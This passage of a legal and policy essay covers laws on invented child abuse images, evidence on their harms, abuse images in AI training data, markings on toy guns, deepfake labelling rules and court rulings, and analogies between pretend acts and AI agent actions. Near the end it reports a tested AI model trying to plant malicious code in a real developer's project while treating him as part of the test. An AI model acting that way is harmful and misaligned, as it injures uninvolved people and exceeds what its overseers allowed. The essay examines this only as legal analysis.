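A wholly invented picture shows no real person, so its maker can't be punished for wronging the person shown. The remaining argument is that such pictures put real children at risk. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the evidence for this too weak in *Ashcroft*, and the judges in *Anderegg* had to follow that decision. Other countries have banned the pictures anyway, partly because they require less proof.

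### Countries that ban the image whatever its origin

England's Protection of Children Act 1978 at first covered only indecent photographs. Image-editing software could produce realistic images that fell outside the Act, and in 1994 Parliament added "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The Act applies if the main impression is that the person shown is a child, even if no such child exists. Making a pseudo-photograph carries up to ten years in prison, and keeping it private is no defence.

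The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 extended the ban on possession to drawings, cartoons and other pictures that nobody would mistake for photographs. In its 2007 consultation, the Home Office admitted that it knew of no research into whether such pictures lead to offences against children. It relied on the belief of police and children's charities that the pictures reinforce abusers' feelings. Perhaps for that reason, the offence is narrower than the one for photographs. The picture must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must either focus on a child's genitals or show one of a list of sexual acts.

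In *R v Sharpe* (2001), Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin of Canada's Supreme Court held that the country's ban on possessing child pornography covers depictions of imaginary children as well as real ones. She accepted that experts disagreed about whether the material incites abuse or substitutes for it, but held that Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", not scientific proof.

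All nine judges upheld the ban, but six added exceptions. One protects anything a person creates alone and keeps solely for personal use, because a private sketch or diary poses little risk to children and banning it comes close to punishing thought. Unlike the decision in *Anderegg*, the exception covers making as well as keeping. It is less clear whether the exception covers AI images. A defendant would call the image generator a tool, like a pencil, while a prosecutor could reply that nobody creates a picture alone when using a model trained on billions of other people's images.

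German law treats all realistic images alike, whether photorealistic or merely lifelike, but punishes only some acts involving cartoons, as Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*. It is a crime to share a cartoon, for example, but not to keep one. Germany extended its possession offence to realistic images in 1997 so that prosecutors would not have to prove that the abuse had happened, an argument the U.S. Supreme Court rejected five years later. Since 2020, German police have been allowed to share computer-generated images in undercover work, because some criminal forums demand new material before they admit anyone. The police may not use a picture of a real child to make these images.

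The European Union's 2011 directive requires member states to ban realistic images of child abuse, even invented ones. It lets them exempt a person who makes such an image and keeps it for private use, if the person used no real abuse material to make it and there is no risk that it will spread.

A replacement is close to becoming law. Parliament approved its negotiating position by 599 votes to 2 in June 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Fight against child sexual abuse*. Jeroen Lenaers, who led the work on it, said that lifelike AI material would be "treated the same as real material". Negotiators for Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on 22 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). EUbusiness reports that the deal criminalises using technology to generate abuse images. Parliament's civil liberties committee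 was due to endorse the deal in November, according to the EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that member states will have three years from adoption to change their laws.

The governments gave their reason in a negotiating text, the Council of the European Union's *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Without citing a study, it states that research has shown viewing abuse material, whether real or only realistic, is "often the first step towards hands-on abuse".

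The table compares the rules for a picture of a child who does not exist.

| | Keeping a realistic image | Keeping a drawing or cartoon | Exception for private creations |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | A crime | A crime if it meets the 2009 Act's test | None |
| Canada | A crime | A crime if sexually explicit, with a defence for art and some other purposes | Yes, if the accused made it alone and keeps it for personal use |
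| Germany | A crime | Not a crime, though sharing it is | None for realistic images |
| EU directive of 2011 | Member states must ban it | Outside the directive unless realistic | Member states may allow one |

### Whether viewing leads to abuse

The judges in *Anderegg* reviewed the research and found it inconclusive. A footnote in LAW.co's text of the opinion gives the most alarming figure, from a 2021 report by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines. The report found that 43.9% of offenders sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during that offence. This category includes sexual abuse of children, but also covers conduct without physical contact.

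That figure can't show that the pictures caused the abuse. The Commission counted earlier conduct, so some of these people may have abused a child first and collected pictures later. It also studied only people who had been caught, and police often find pictures because they are already investigating someone for abuse. The footnote quotes a 2009 psychology paper that leaves three explanations open: fantasies may encourage the acts, fantasies may be a way to relive past acts, or something else, such as a strong sex drive, may produce both.

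Studies that follow offenders after conviction are a better test. For its 2021 report, the Commission tracked 1,093 people convicted of offences such as possessing or distributing the material. Police rearrested 4.3% of them for a sex offence within three years. In 2011 the psychologist Michael Seto and colleagues combined nine follow-up studies of 2,630 online offenders and found that about 2% had committed a known contact offence within one and a half to six years.

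These rates are low, but official records miss a great deal of abuse. Seto's team found that about 12% of offenders had an official record of a prior contact offence, but in the few studies that asked offenders directly, 55% admitted one. Some of those convicted were also in prison or under supervision, which may have kept them from offending.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an anonymous survey of people looking for abuse material on the dark web, who had not necessarily been caught. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites this survey, by Insoll and colleagues. Respondents who viewed abuse material more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact with children, and 42% of all respondents said they had sought such contact online after viewing the material. But people chose whether to respond,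 nobody could check their answers, and the most frequent viewers may have had the strongest sexual interest in children to begin with.

Nearly all this research concerns images of real children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues discuss AI images, but they rely mostly on theory and on reports from dark web forums, where some users discussed sharing generated pictures as a "gateway" to real ones. Those reports are evidence of what the users intended, but they don't establish that sharing generated pictures leads people to real ones.

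People who view abuse images are much more likely than others to have abused a child, but there is little evidence that viewing causes someone to become an abuser. It may still increase the danger from people who have other risk factors. The Sentencing Commission's 2012 report, which the judges also quoted, found that most research suggests viewing does not cause offending "in the absence of other risk factors".

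A long-term study of people who had not been arrested could help settle the question. Researchers could recruit them through helplines for people worried about their sexual thoughts, assess their risk at the start, and compare those who view only generated images with those who view real ones or none. They could not ethically assign people to these groups, so they would have to account for other differences between the groups.

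### Whether the images help offenders groom children

Offenders show children sexual pictures to make abuse seem normal, and the judges in *Anderegg* cited three earlier appeals as examples. Realistic generated pictures could serve the same purpose. According to the government, Anderegg sent some to a minor.

But most of the newer evidence concerns altered pictures of real children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a study of reports of financial sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual images of a child unless the child pays. Of the reports that described the offender's methods, 11% involved fabricated images of the victim. A picture of an invented child would be useless for this kind of blackmail, which needs the victim's own face. The "nudify" apps that pupils use on classmates also depend on pictures of real children. In a separate survey, one in ten minors said they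 knew of peers who had made explicit AI images of other children.

The evidence shows that invented pictures can be used for grooming, but not that they work better than adult pornography, which offenders can easily get. This is a good reason to punish anyone who sends such a picture to a child, as the law in England and the United States already does. It is a weaker reason to punish someone who shows the picture to nobody. To learn more, researchers could use the chat logs that police seize in grooming cases to record which kinds of picture an offender sent and whether the child then agreed to meet or to send pictures.

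### Whether they replace real images or feed demand

The Supreme Court suggested in *Ashcroft* that convincing fakes would drive real abuse images out of the market. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri argued in 2018 that material made without a child might give some people an alternative to abuse.

The best-known evidence for this comes from the Czech Republic, where pornography became widely available after the fall of communism in 1989 and possessing child pornography remained legal until 2007. Milton Diamond and colleagues reported in 2011 that recorded child sexual abuse fell after pornography became widely available. But policing, family life and people's willingness to report crimes changed in the same years, and the study did not measure what any individual offender watched. The pictures in circulation also included real children, so the study did not test whether images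 made without harming children could act as a substitute for abuse.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the comparison with supplying drugs under medical supervision, because a clinic controls the dose, while someone with an image generator can make pictures as numerous and extreme as he likes. They don't rule out tightly controlled synthetic material in treatment, but they think anyone who calls AI abuse images harmless must produce extraordinary evidence. That standard is sensible for a clinic considering such a treatment, but a criminal court normally requires the state to prove its case, and the evidence that the images increase abuse is also thin.

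Some buyers seem to want images of real children, not invented ones. In 2024 an English court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. He had used software to turn customers' photographs of real children, many of whom the customers knew, into abuse images. He had also encouraged some of his contacts to rape children. Images of an invented child would not have satisfied those customers, though other people may accept them.

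If generated pictures were quickly replacing real ones, the amount of real material should be falling. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, confirmed about 7% more reports of abuse material in 2025 than in 2024, even as AI material grew rapidly. This is a reason to doubt large-scale replacement, but the total also depends on how much the charity searches, and old files continue to circulate for decades. There is no good evidence either that generated images replace real ones or that they increase demand for them. Police who monitor file-sharing networks could test both ideas by checking whether users who begin to download generated images then download fewer real ones or more.

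### How much of the investigators' work is caused by invented images

NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child sexual exploitation, received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. These counts alone don't show that fakes are overwhelming the police.

But Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and concerned suspected abuse images in material it had collected to train AI models, not generated pictures. NCMEC said Amazon had given too little information about where the files came from for police to act on them. The count also includes altered photographs of real children and requests that people typed into chatbots, so it does not measure wholly invented images.

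The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has people look at the pictures, and its numbers are much smaller. In 2024 it acted on 245 reports of AI material, out of about 291,000 reports of all kinds, and 193 of the 245 contained images realistic enough to count as pseudo-photographs. *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026) gives a 154% rise in realistic AI imagery in 2025, which would make about 490 such reports. Videos grew much faster, from 13 to 3,440. A single report can cover a web page with thousands of pictures, so the AI share of all files may be larger than the AI share of reports.

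In an earlier study in 2023, IWF analysts found 20,254 AI images posted in one month on a single dark web forum, and assessed the 11,108 most likely to be illegal. They judged 2,562 to be illegal pseudo-photographs and 416 to be illegal under the 2009 Act's test for drawings. The assessment took 87.5 hours, or about half a minute per image. But the analysts only had to decide whether each image was illegal. Police who think an image shows a real child also have to identify and find the child, which can take weeks.

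Those categories sort pictures by how realistic they look, so a pseudo-photograph may show either a child who never existed or a known victim whose face somebody has added to a new scene. Altered pictures can do more damage to an investigation. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that AI editing can remove details that police use to trace a child, and that reports to bodies such as NCMEC don't always mention that AI was involved.

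The claim about the burden on investigators is the best supported of the older ones, although nobody has measured how much of that burden comes from wholly invented images. A ban would not remove much of it, because the police would still have to look for the child in case there is one. In England and Germany, prosecutors can convict someone without proving that a child exists, but that only saves work at trial. A ban helps the police only if it reduces the number of pictures in circulation. Specialist police units could measure the share of their work that comes from invented images by recording how many hours they spend on files that turn out to be generated.

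### Abuse images in training data

In *Ashcroft* (2002), the government did not argue that making a virtual image hurt any particular child. Wilder (2024) points out this omission in *Virtual Vice*, a student article that urges the Supreme Court to reconsider the case, and argues that AI has since tied such images to real abuse. Image generators are trained on very large collections of existing pictures. If some of those pictures are photographs of abuse, a real child's suffering has contributed to the generated image, even when the child it shows is imaginary.

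The main audit confirmed that this had happened. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers had used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, the model that Anderegg allegedly used. Thiel checked images that the dataset's software had marked as probably unsafe against digital fingerprints of known abuse material. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them before he published. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working and fingerprints can find only images that have already been catalogued.

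LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it at once. In August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 links that child protection groups and Stanford had helped it identify. Around the same time, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but other people had already copied it. Large AI companies have promised to check their training data for abuse material, and Amazon's reports suggest that such checks find a great deal of it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that these checks are still not universal.

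The problem goes beyond image generators. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 120 pictures of identified or known victims in NudeNet, a collection that researchers had used to build software for detecting nudity.

The implications for a generated picture are less clear. A model can make an abuse image without having trained on any, by combining what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Abuse images also made up fewer than one in a million of the images in LAION-5B, by Thiel's count. And if their presence tainted everything the model makes, a picture of a mountain would be as tainted as a picture of a child.

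In his concurrence in *Anderegg*, Judge Lee suggested that demand for generated images might increase demand for real ones to train on. This is unlikely with a collection like LAION-5B, whose makers gathered links automatically and paid no abuser for them. The concern is more serious when someone adapts a model with a small set of abuse photographs, since that person has a reason to look for more. Possessing those photographs is already illegal, and in most countries so is possessing the adapted model's images if they show a recognisable victim. The evidence therefore suggests a real wrong, committed mostly by the people who collect the data and train the models, whose liability is a separate question.

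Training two otherwise identical models, one with abuse images and one without, and comparing what they can produce could show how much those images contribute to a model's ability to generate new ones. Nobody could lawfully run the experiment in this form, because both the training and the testing would involve illegal images. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations test whether existing models can generate abuse images. Such tests would at least show whether models trained on data cleaned of such images can still generate them.

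The answer could affect who qualifies for the EU's private-use exemption, which applies only if the maker used no real abuse material to produce the image. Someone who makes a picture with an early version of Stable Diffusion has used none himself and probably does not know what the model was trained on. A court would have to decide whether the developer's use counts against him.

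## Whether a label or visible mark makes an imitation harmless

Instead of banning an imitation, a legislature can require a mark that identifies it as one. American size limits on pictures of banknotes work this way, since nobody can spend a half-size bill. Toy guns sold in the United States have carried coloured markings since 1989, and since August 2026 European Union law has required labels on many AI-generated images, voices and videos. A mark can help only if the harm comes from people being fooled and they notice the mark in time.

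### Colours on toy guns

Congress passed the marking rule in 1988, after police officers had shot children and adults who were holding toys. The U.S. Code's *Penalties for entering into commerce of imitation firearms* makes a blaze orange plug in the barrel the standard marking. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which took over the rules in 2022, may approve other markings and waive the requirement for props used only in theatre, film or television. CPSC's *Toy, Look-Alike, and Imitation Firearms Business Guidance* lists three alternatives: an orange band around the muzzle, a body made entirely of see-through material, or an exterior that is wholly or mainly white or a bright colour. Traditional BB, paintball and pellet guns need no marking, though many look just like firearms.

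The English rule depends on how the whole object looks. Under the Violent Crime Reduction Act 2006, an imitation still counts as realistic if only an expert, a close examination or an attempt to fire it would reveal the difference. It does not count as realistic if its size, shape or main colour is wrong for a real gun. *The Violent Crime Reduction Act 2006 (Realistic Imitation Firearms) Regulations 2007* list seven bright colours and transparent material as unrealistic. White is not on the list, although the American rule allows it. An orange plug on a black pistol would not change its main colour.

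The two countries also treat the removal of a mark differently. In England it is an offence to modify an imitation to make it realistic, so someone who paints a green pistol black commits a crime unless an exception applies. The American statute covers people who make, ship, transport or receive unmarked imitations, but it does not expressly mention an owner who paints over the plug.

### What police officers noticed in two seconds

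The 1988 law also ordered a test of the markings. *Test of the Visibility of Toy and Replica Handgun Markings* (Carlson and Finn, 1989) analysed 687 staged confrontations with 86 officers at an FBI training site. The officers read that they were answering a call about an armed prowler. An actor then walked out of an alley, turned and aimed a pistol at them, all in about two seconds. The officers carried unloaded revolvers and could not take cover.

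| The actor's pistol | Confrontations | How often the officer fired |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate replica, unmarked | 284 | 98% |
| Accurate replica, orange plug | 201 | 96% |
| Water pistol, orange band | 52 | 77% |
| Water pistol, mostly white | 49 | 59% |
| Water pistol, orange and purple | 50 | 56% |
| Water pistol, see-through green | 51 | 33% |

The orange plug made almost no difference. Several officers said they could not see it until the pistol was pointing straight at them, and by then they had fired. Officers who shot at the white pistol said it looked like stainless steel or nickel plate, which supports leaving white off the English list. The plug is still the standard American marking.

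The test does not isolate the effect of colour, because the plug was in an accurate replica while the other markings were on plastic water pistols, and the green pistol was a different model from the rest. The conditions also encouraged shooting, and officers with time to take cover might have fired less often. But Carlson and Finn thought the markings would rank in roughly the same order under other conditions. That seems likely, since a colour that covers the whole toy is easier to see than a plug in its barrel.

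About 40% of the officers fired at every pistol they saw. Some fired even when they realised the pistol was a toy, because a criminal could paint a real gun to look like one. Any label that is easy to copy has this weakness, because people who take it as proof of safety can mistake a dangerous object for a harmless one.

Nobody knows how many lives the markings have saved. *Information Generally Not Available on Toy Gun Issues* (2003), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found very little data. It describes a survey of 458 police agencies, 31 of which reported a total of 105 incidents between January 1985 and September 1989 in which officers used force because they mistook a toy for a real gun. Nearly all of that period came before the marking rule took effect. In 2003 the Justice Department's statistics bureau had no plans to repeat the survey, so there is no later figure for comparison.

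The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings gives a better count of deaths. CBS News' *86 people carrying fake or toy guns killed by police* reports 43 such deaths in 2015 and 43 in 2016. Caplin News, a newsroom at Florida International University, later counted 263 among 7,139 deaths in the database, or nearly 4%. All but five of the 263 were adults, and many of the guns had orange tips painted black. The count includes BB and pellet guns, which don't have to be marked, so it can't show how often an officer overlooked a mark.

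The best-known victim is 12-year-old Tamir Rice, whom a Cleveland police officer shot in 2014 within seconds of arriving at a park. The boy had an airsoft pistol, a replica that fires plastic pellets, and its orange tip was missing.

### Labels on synthetic media in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to companies that provide AI systems and to those who use them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* says providers must mark generated output in a way that software can detect, and the marks must be "effective, reliable, robust and interoperable". The Commission's *Article 50*, the official text, requires anyone who deploys a system to make a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition covers realistic fakes of existing places, objects and events as well as people.

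The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), providers had to mark the output of new systems from the same date, but had until 2 December for systems already on the market. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and that content published before the rules began needs no label. The Commission has issued a voluntary code of practice and non-binding guidelines. It is too early to tell how well any of this works.

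As with toy guns, the duty to disclose applies even when no one means to deceive. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* bases this point on the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. For these, the disclosure can take a form that does not spoil the work, such as a notice in a film's opening credits.

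The Act's duty to disclose does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If the restaurant employees in Elyria had made their fake robbery picture in Europe as a private joke, they would probably have had no duty to label it. The company behind the image generator would have had to mark the file, but the mark could have been invisible. The owner, looking at the picture on his phone, would have had no reason to run a detector before calling the police.

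Marks also get lost. OpenAI's Sora 2 video app, released in autumn 2025, put a visible watermark on its videos, and within days websites were offering to remove it. That October, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with a standard digital record of its origin to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a notice in the description. Article 50 imposes no duty on a private person who crops out a label. Daniel Dennett proposed severe penalties for removing watermarks, but a platform that automatically strips a record of origin may not intend to mislead anyone.

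### Whether people can recognise a fake without a label

Labels matter partly because viewers can't reliably recognise fakes for themselves. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers with more than 86,000 participants and found that people correctly classified media as real or fake about 56% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. The figure for video was about 57%.

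Newer experiments give similar results. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 on an online quiz that asked more than 12,500 people to tell real images from generated ones. Across about 287,000 judgements, people were right 62% of the time. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. People taking such a quiz know that some of the images are fake, so they are probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through the news.

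In a study published the same year, Katie Gray and colleagues tested how well 664 people could spot computer-generated faces. Without training, ordinary participants identified only 31% of the generated faces as fake, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Five minutes of training on common errors, such as oddly placed teeth, raised the figure to 51%. Such training may not help for long, because newer generators make fewer of these errors.

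Cloned voices are at least as hard to detect. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real speaker's voice belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. These listeners were calm and knew they were in an experiment, unlike a mother who hears her daughter crying on the phone.

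### Whether a warning stops a fake from affecting judgement

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, tested warnings in three experiments published in 2026, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. When the researchers asked about the person's guilt, most participants still relied on the confession, including many who said they believed the warning.

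This is troubling for anyone who hopes labels will protect reputations, since a fake confession is no evidence of guilt. But the experiment may exaggerate the problem. Participants had little other information, while a juror or an employer would usually have other evidence. Some participants may also have thought the researchers wanted them to use the video, a possibility Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge.

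In two other experiments, published in 2025, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed social media posts to 7,579 Americans. Every label they tested reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change how likely people were to engage with the posts. A person may share a picture they know is fake because it is funny or flatters their side.

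Labels seem to have less effect on written arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans short AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them did not significantly change that effect, although almost all readers believed the label. This result is less worrying than the one about confessions, because a good argument for paying student athletes is no worse if a machine wrote it, whereas a video of a confession is worthless as evidence if the person never confessed.

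### American rulings on political deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labeled it a parody in the title, but Elon Musk shared the video on X without the word "parody". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed new laws on election deepfakes.

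One of the laws banned materially deceptive election content and exempted satire only if it carried a label as large as the largest other text in the video. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez found that a label of that size would fill the whole screen of Kohls's video. He also objected that the state was forcing a satirist to deliver a message he did not want to deliver. In October 2024 Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and leaving in place only a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only recordings. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

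The same month, he struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. His reason this time was that the law conflicted with section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Much of the court's reasoning about labels in *Kohls* concerned their size. A small notice at the end of the video, which might satisfy the European rule for satire, would have left the joke intact. California would still have had to justify making Kohls add it, and viewers who stopped watching after ten seconds would not have seen it. A label prominent enough to reach every viewer is more likely to spoil the satire.

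Minnesota instead makes it a crime to spread an unauthorised deepfake shortly before an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result, but only if the fake is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it. She held that Kohls was in no danger of prosecution because he labelled his videos as parody and no reasonable person would take them for real. She also held that Franson, who had waited 16 months to sue, had waited too long for someone seeking an emergency order.

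The ruling left the Minnesota law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional, and X filed its own challenge that April. Under the ruling, a label helps keep a satirical video outside the law, though the law does not require one. It is less clear what happens to someone who shares the same video without the label. An ordinary viewer might recognise the Harris video as a joke from its words alone, but a subtler parody might be recognisable only from its title.

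### Harms that a label does not reach

A label works best when the person at risk sees it before deciding what to do. An insurer who learns that a photograph of a dented car is AI-generated can refuse to pay. But a fraudster has good reason to omit or remove the label, just as a robber has reason to paint over the orange plug on a toy gun. The man who posed as the lawyer for Sharon Brightwell's daughter would not have told Brightwell that the voice she heard was cloned. Hidden marks may work better against fraudsters if banks and telephone companies check for them automatically, although a criminal can choose a model that adds no mark.

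A label does little for a woman shown in a sexual deepfake because, as Sobel argues, her injury does not depend on deception. A label would also do little to reassure Caitlin Roper about a video depicting her murder, because she already knows the video is fake and is worried about what the sender may do next.

The EU has accepted that labels are not enough for sexual images. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises amendments to the AI Act banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. FEDIL reports that the grace period for this ban ended on 2 December 2026. A company therefore cannot escape the ban by watermarking the output of a nudification app.

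### Genuine recordings that people dismiss as fake

As people learn that convincing fakes exist, it becomes easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) mentions two examples. Donald Trump falsely claimed in 2024 that photographs of large crowds at Harris's rallies were fake, and some people accused a real British politician of being AI-generated.

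Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When a politician falsely dismissed a report of a scandal as misinformation, support for the politician rose if participants had only read about the scandal, but mostly did not if they had seen a video of it. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were much rarer, so video may offer less protection against such denials now.

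Labels can make the problem worse. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe the false headlines that did not. If viewers come to expect a label on every fake, they may find an unlabelled fake more trustworthy. Mistaken labels can also mislead people. In experiments with 4,976 British and American participants, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that an "AI-generated" label made people think headlines were less accurate even when the headlines were true and humans had written them. Someone could therefore try to discredit a genuine video by falsely labelling it.

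Diamantis and colleagues are more hopeful about courts. They assume that some fakes will eventually be impossible to detect, and argue that courts can cope because they have never been able to take evidence at face value. Witnesses lie, and people faked photographs long before computers. Lawyers can test a recording without a detector by asking who made it, who has handled it since and whether it fits the other evidence.

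That is persuasive for a trial, where each side has an interest in exposing the other's fakes and the jury hears from both. It is less reassuring for a voter who sees a video on the morning of an election, or a dispatcher who must choose whether to send armed officers, because they may have little more time to decide than the officers in the alley had.

Another approach is to mark genuine recordings instead of fakes. Some cameras now attach a digital signature that shows when the device took a picture and whether anyone has altered the file since. A news agency can use these signatures to defend its photographs against false claims that they are AI-generated. But a bystander who films a police shooting on an old phone will have no signature, and if viewers expect one, they may disbelieve the only recording of what happened.

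## Whether a pretend action by an AI agent is still an act

An AI agent can mistake a real person for a fictional one, much as a viewer can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. In July 2026, a model that a British government institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. In its reasoning, the model treated the stranger as a character in the test, but the stranger was a real developer with no connection to the test.

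Courts have long dealt with people who hurt someone while they thought they were pretending, and with people who attempted crimes that turned out to be impossible. These cases show which mistakes matter, and why. They are only a comparison for AI agents, because English and American law do not treat an AI model as a person who can commit an offence. Who should answer for an agent is a separate question.

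### How a sentence becomes an action

The model inside an AI agent only produces text. A developer gives it a list of tools, such as a program that sends email, and explains how to word a request for each. When the model writes a request in the right form, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request.

Suppose a model writes "Pay £5,000 to Mr Harris." No money moves if the sentence is part of a short story, but it does if the model sends the sentence as a request to a payment tool. Austin thought that an actor's promise is void because it is made on stage. Payment software cannot detect that kind of context, so it carries out any valid request, even one the model wrote as the next line of a story.

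A tester can also connect the model to a simulator that pays nobody and replies "Payment sent". The model receives the same kind of text in both cases, so it has to work out from other details whether the payment is real. There are four possible combinations:

| | The situation is real | The situation is pretend |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes it as real | An ordinary act, with no mistake to excuse it | An impossible attempt, such as smuggling a harmless powder in the belief that it is heroin |
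| The agent takes it as pretend | A mistaken pretence, such as a prank that kills somebody | An ordinary game, rehearsal or simulation |

### A prank that killed a man

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died on the way to hospital. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a prank for a television show and that men had paid them to play similar pranks on other strangers.

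Malaysian prosecutors charged both women with murder. If their account was true, they had made a mistake of fact that removed the mental element of the offence, because a person who thinks she is wiping baby oil on someone's face does not intend to kill him. In English law, such a mistake does not have to be reasonable when an offence requires intention. It is enough that the defendant honestly held the belief, although jurors may doubt that she did if the belief is very foolish.

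The trial judge ruled in 2018 that there was enough evidence for the case to continue. He thought security footage of the women hurrying to wash their hands suggested they knew the liquid was dangerous. In March 2019 prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah without explaining why. Huong pleaded guilty the next month to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means, and left prison in May. No court made a final ruling on whether the women had believed they were taking part in a prank.

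If they had, the law would treat them as innocent agents, people who unknowingly carry out someone else's crime, and the men who supplied the poison would be the murderers. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's small child found it and gave some to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder even though neither the nurse nor the child knew about her plan.

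The women's own account does not excuse everything they did. Even if they thought they were playing a prank and did not intend to kill Kim, they intended to touch him without his agreement, and in English law it is a battery to smear even a harmless oil on an unwilling stranger.

### Who should have checked the gun

In *R v Lamb* (1967), a man pointed a revolver at his best friend as a joke and pulled the trigger, killing him. Both men knew that the revolver held two bullets, but neither bullet was opposite the barrel, and they did not understand that the cylinder turns before the gun fires.

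The Court of Appeal quashed Lamb's conviction for manslaughter. He had not meant to hurt or frighten his friend, who was enjoying the joke, so there was no assault. Lamb could be guilty only if he had been criminally negligent, and the trial judge had not put that question properly to the jury. Experts had testified that someone unfamiliar with revolvers could easily make the same mistake.

Negligence was also central to the shooting on the set of the film *Rust* in New Mexico in October 2021. Alec Baldwin was rehearsing with a revolver that was supposed to contain only dummy rounds. It fired a live round, which killed the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins, and wounded the director. Baldwin said he had not pulled the trigger.

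The criminal cases were about who had failed to take care, since nobody suggested that Baldwin wanted to shoot anyone. A jury convicted Hannah Gutierrez-Reed, the armourer in charge of the film's guns, of involuntary manslaughter, and a judge sentenced her to 18 months. The assistant director who handled safety on the set pleaded no contest to negligent use of a deadly weapon. In July 2024 a judge dismissed the case against Baldwin during his trial because the state had withheld evidence about ammunition, so no jury decided how far an actor may rely on others' word that a gun is safe.

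An honest belief that a scene is pretend can defeat a charge that requires intention, but may not defeat one that requires only carelessness. Checking whether the scene is real matters more when a mistake could do more harm.

### Crimes that could not succeed

Customs officers stopped Pyare Shivpuri with a suitcase that he thought contained heroin or cannabis. The packages in his possession actually contained snuff or similar harmless vegetable matter. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld his convictions for attempting to deal with illegally imported drugs, which required it to overrule its own decision from a year earlier.

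Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the full offence impossible. The person must intend to commit the offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. Shivpuri intended to deal in illegal drugs and had gone well past preparation, so the contents of the packages did not matter.

Section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, reaches the same result. It covers a person who purposely does what would be a crime "if the attendant circumstances were as he believes them to be". Another section lets a judge reduce or dismiss a charge when the method was so unlikely to work that neither the act nor the person was a public danger, as when someone tries to kill an enemy with a spell.

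English law thus judges Shivpuri by the facts as he believed them to be, which makes his harmless act criminal. It would judge Aisyah the same way on a murder charge, so her belief could excuse a deadly act. If this rule were applied to AI agents, an attack on a simulated company would count against a model that took the company to be real.

### Permission to break in

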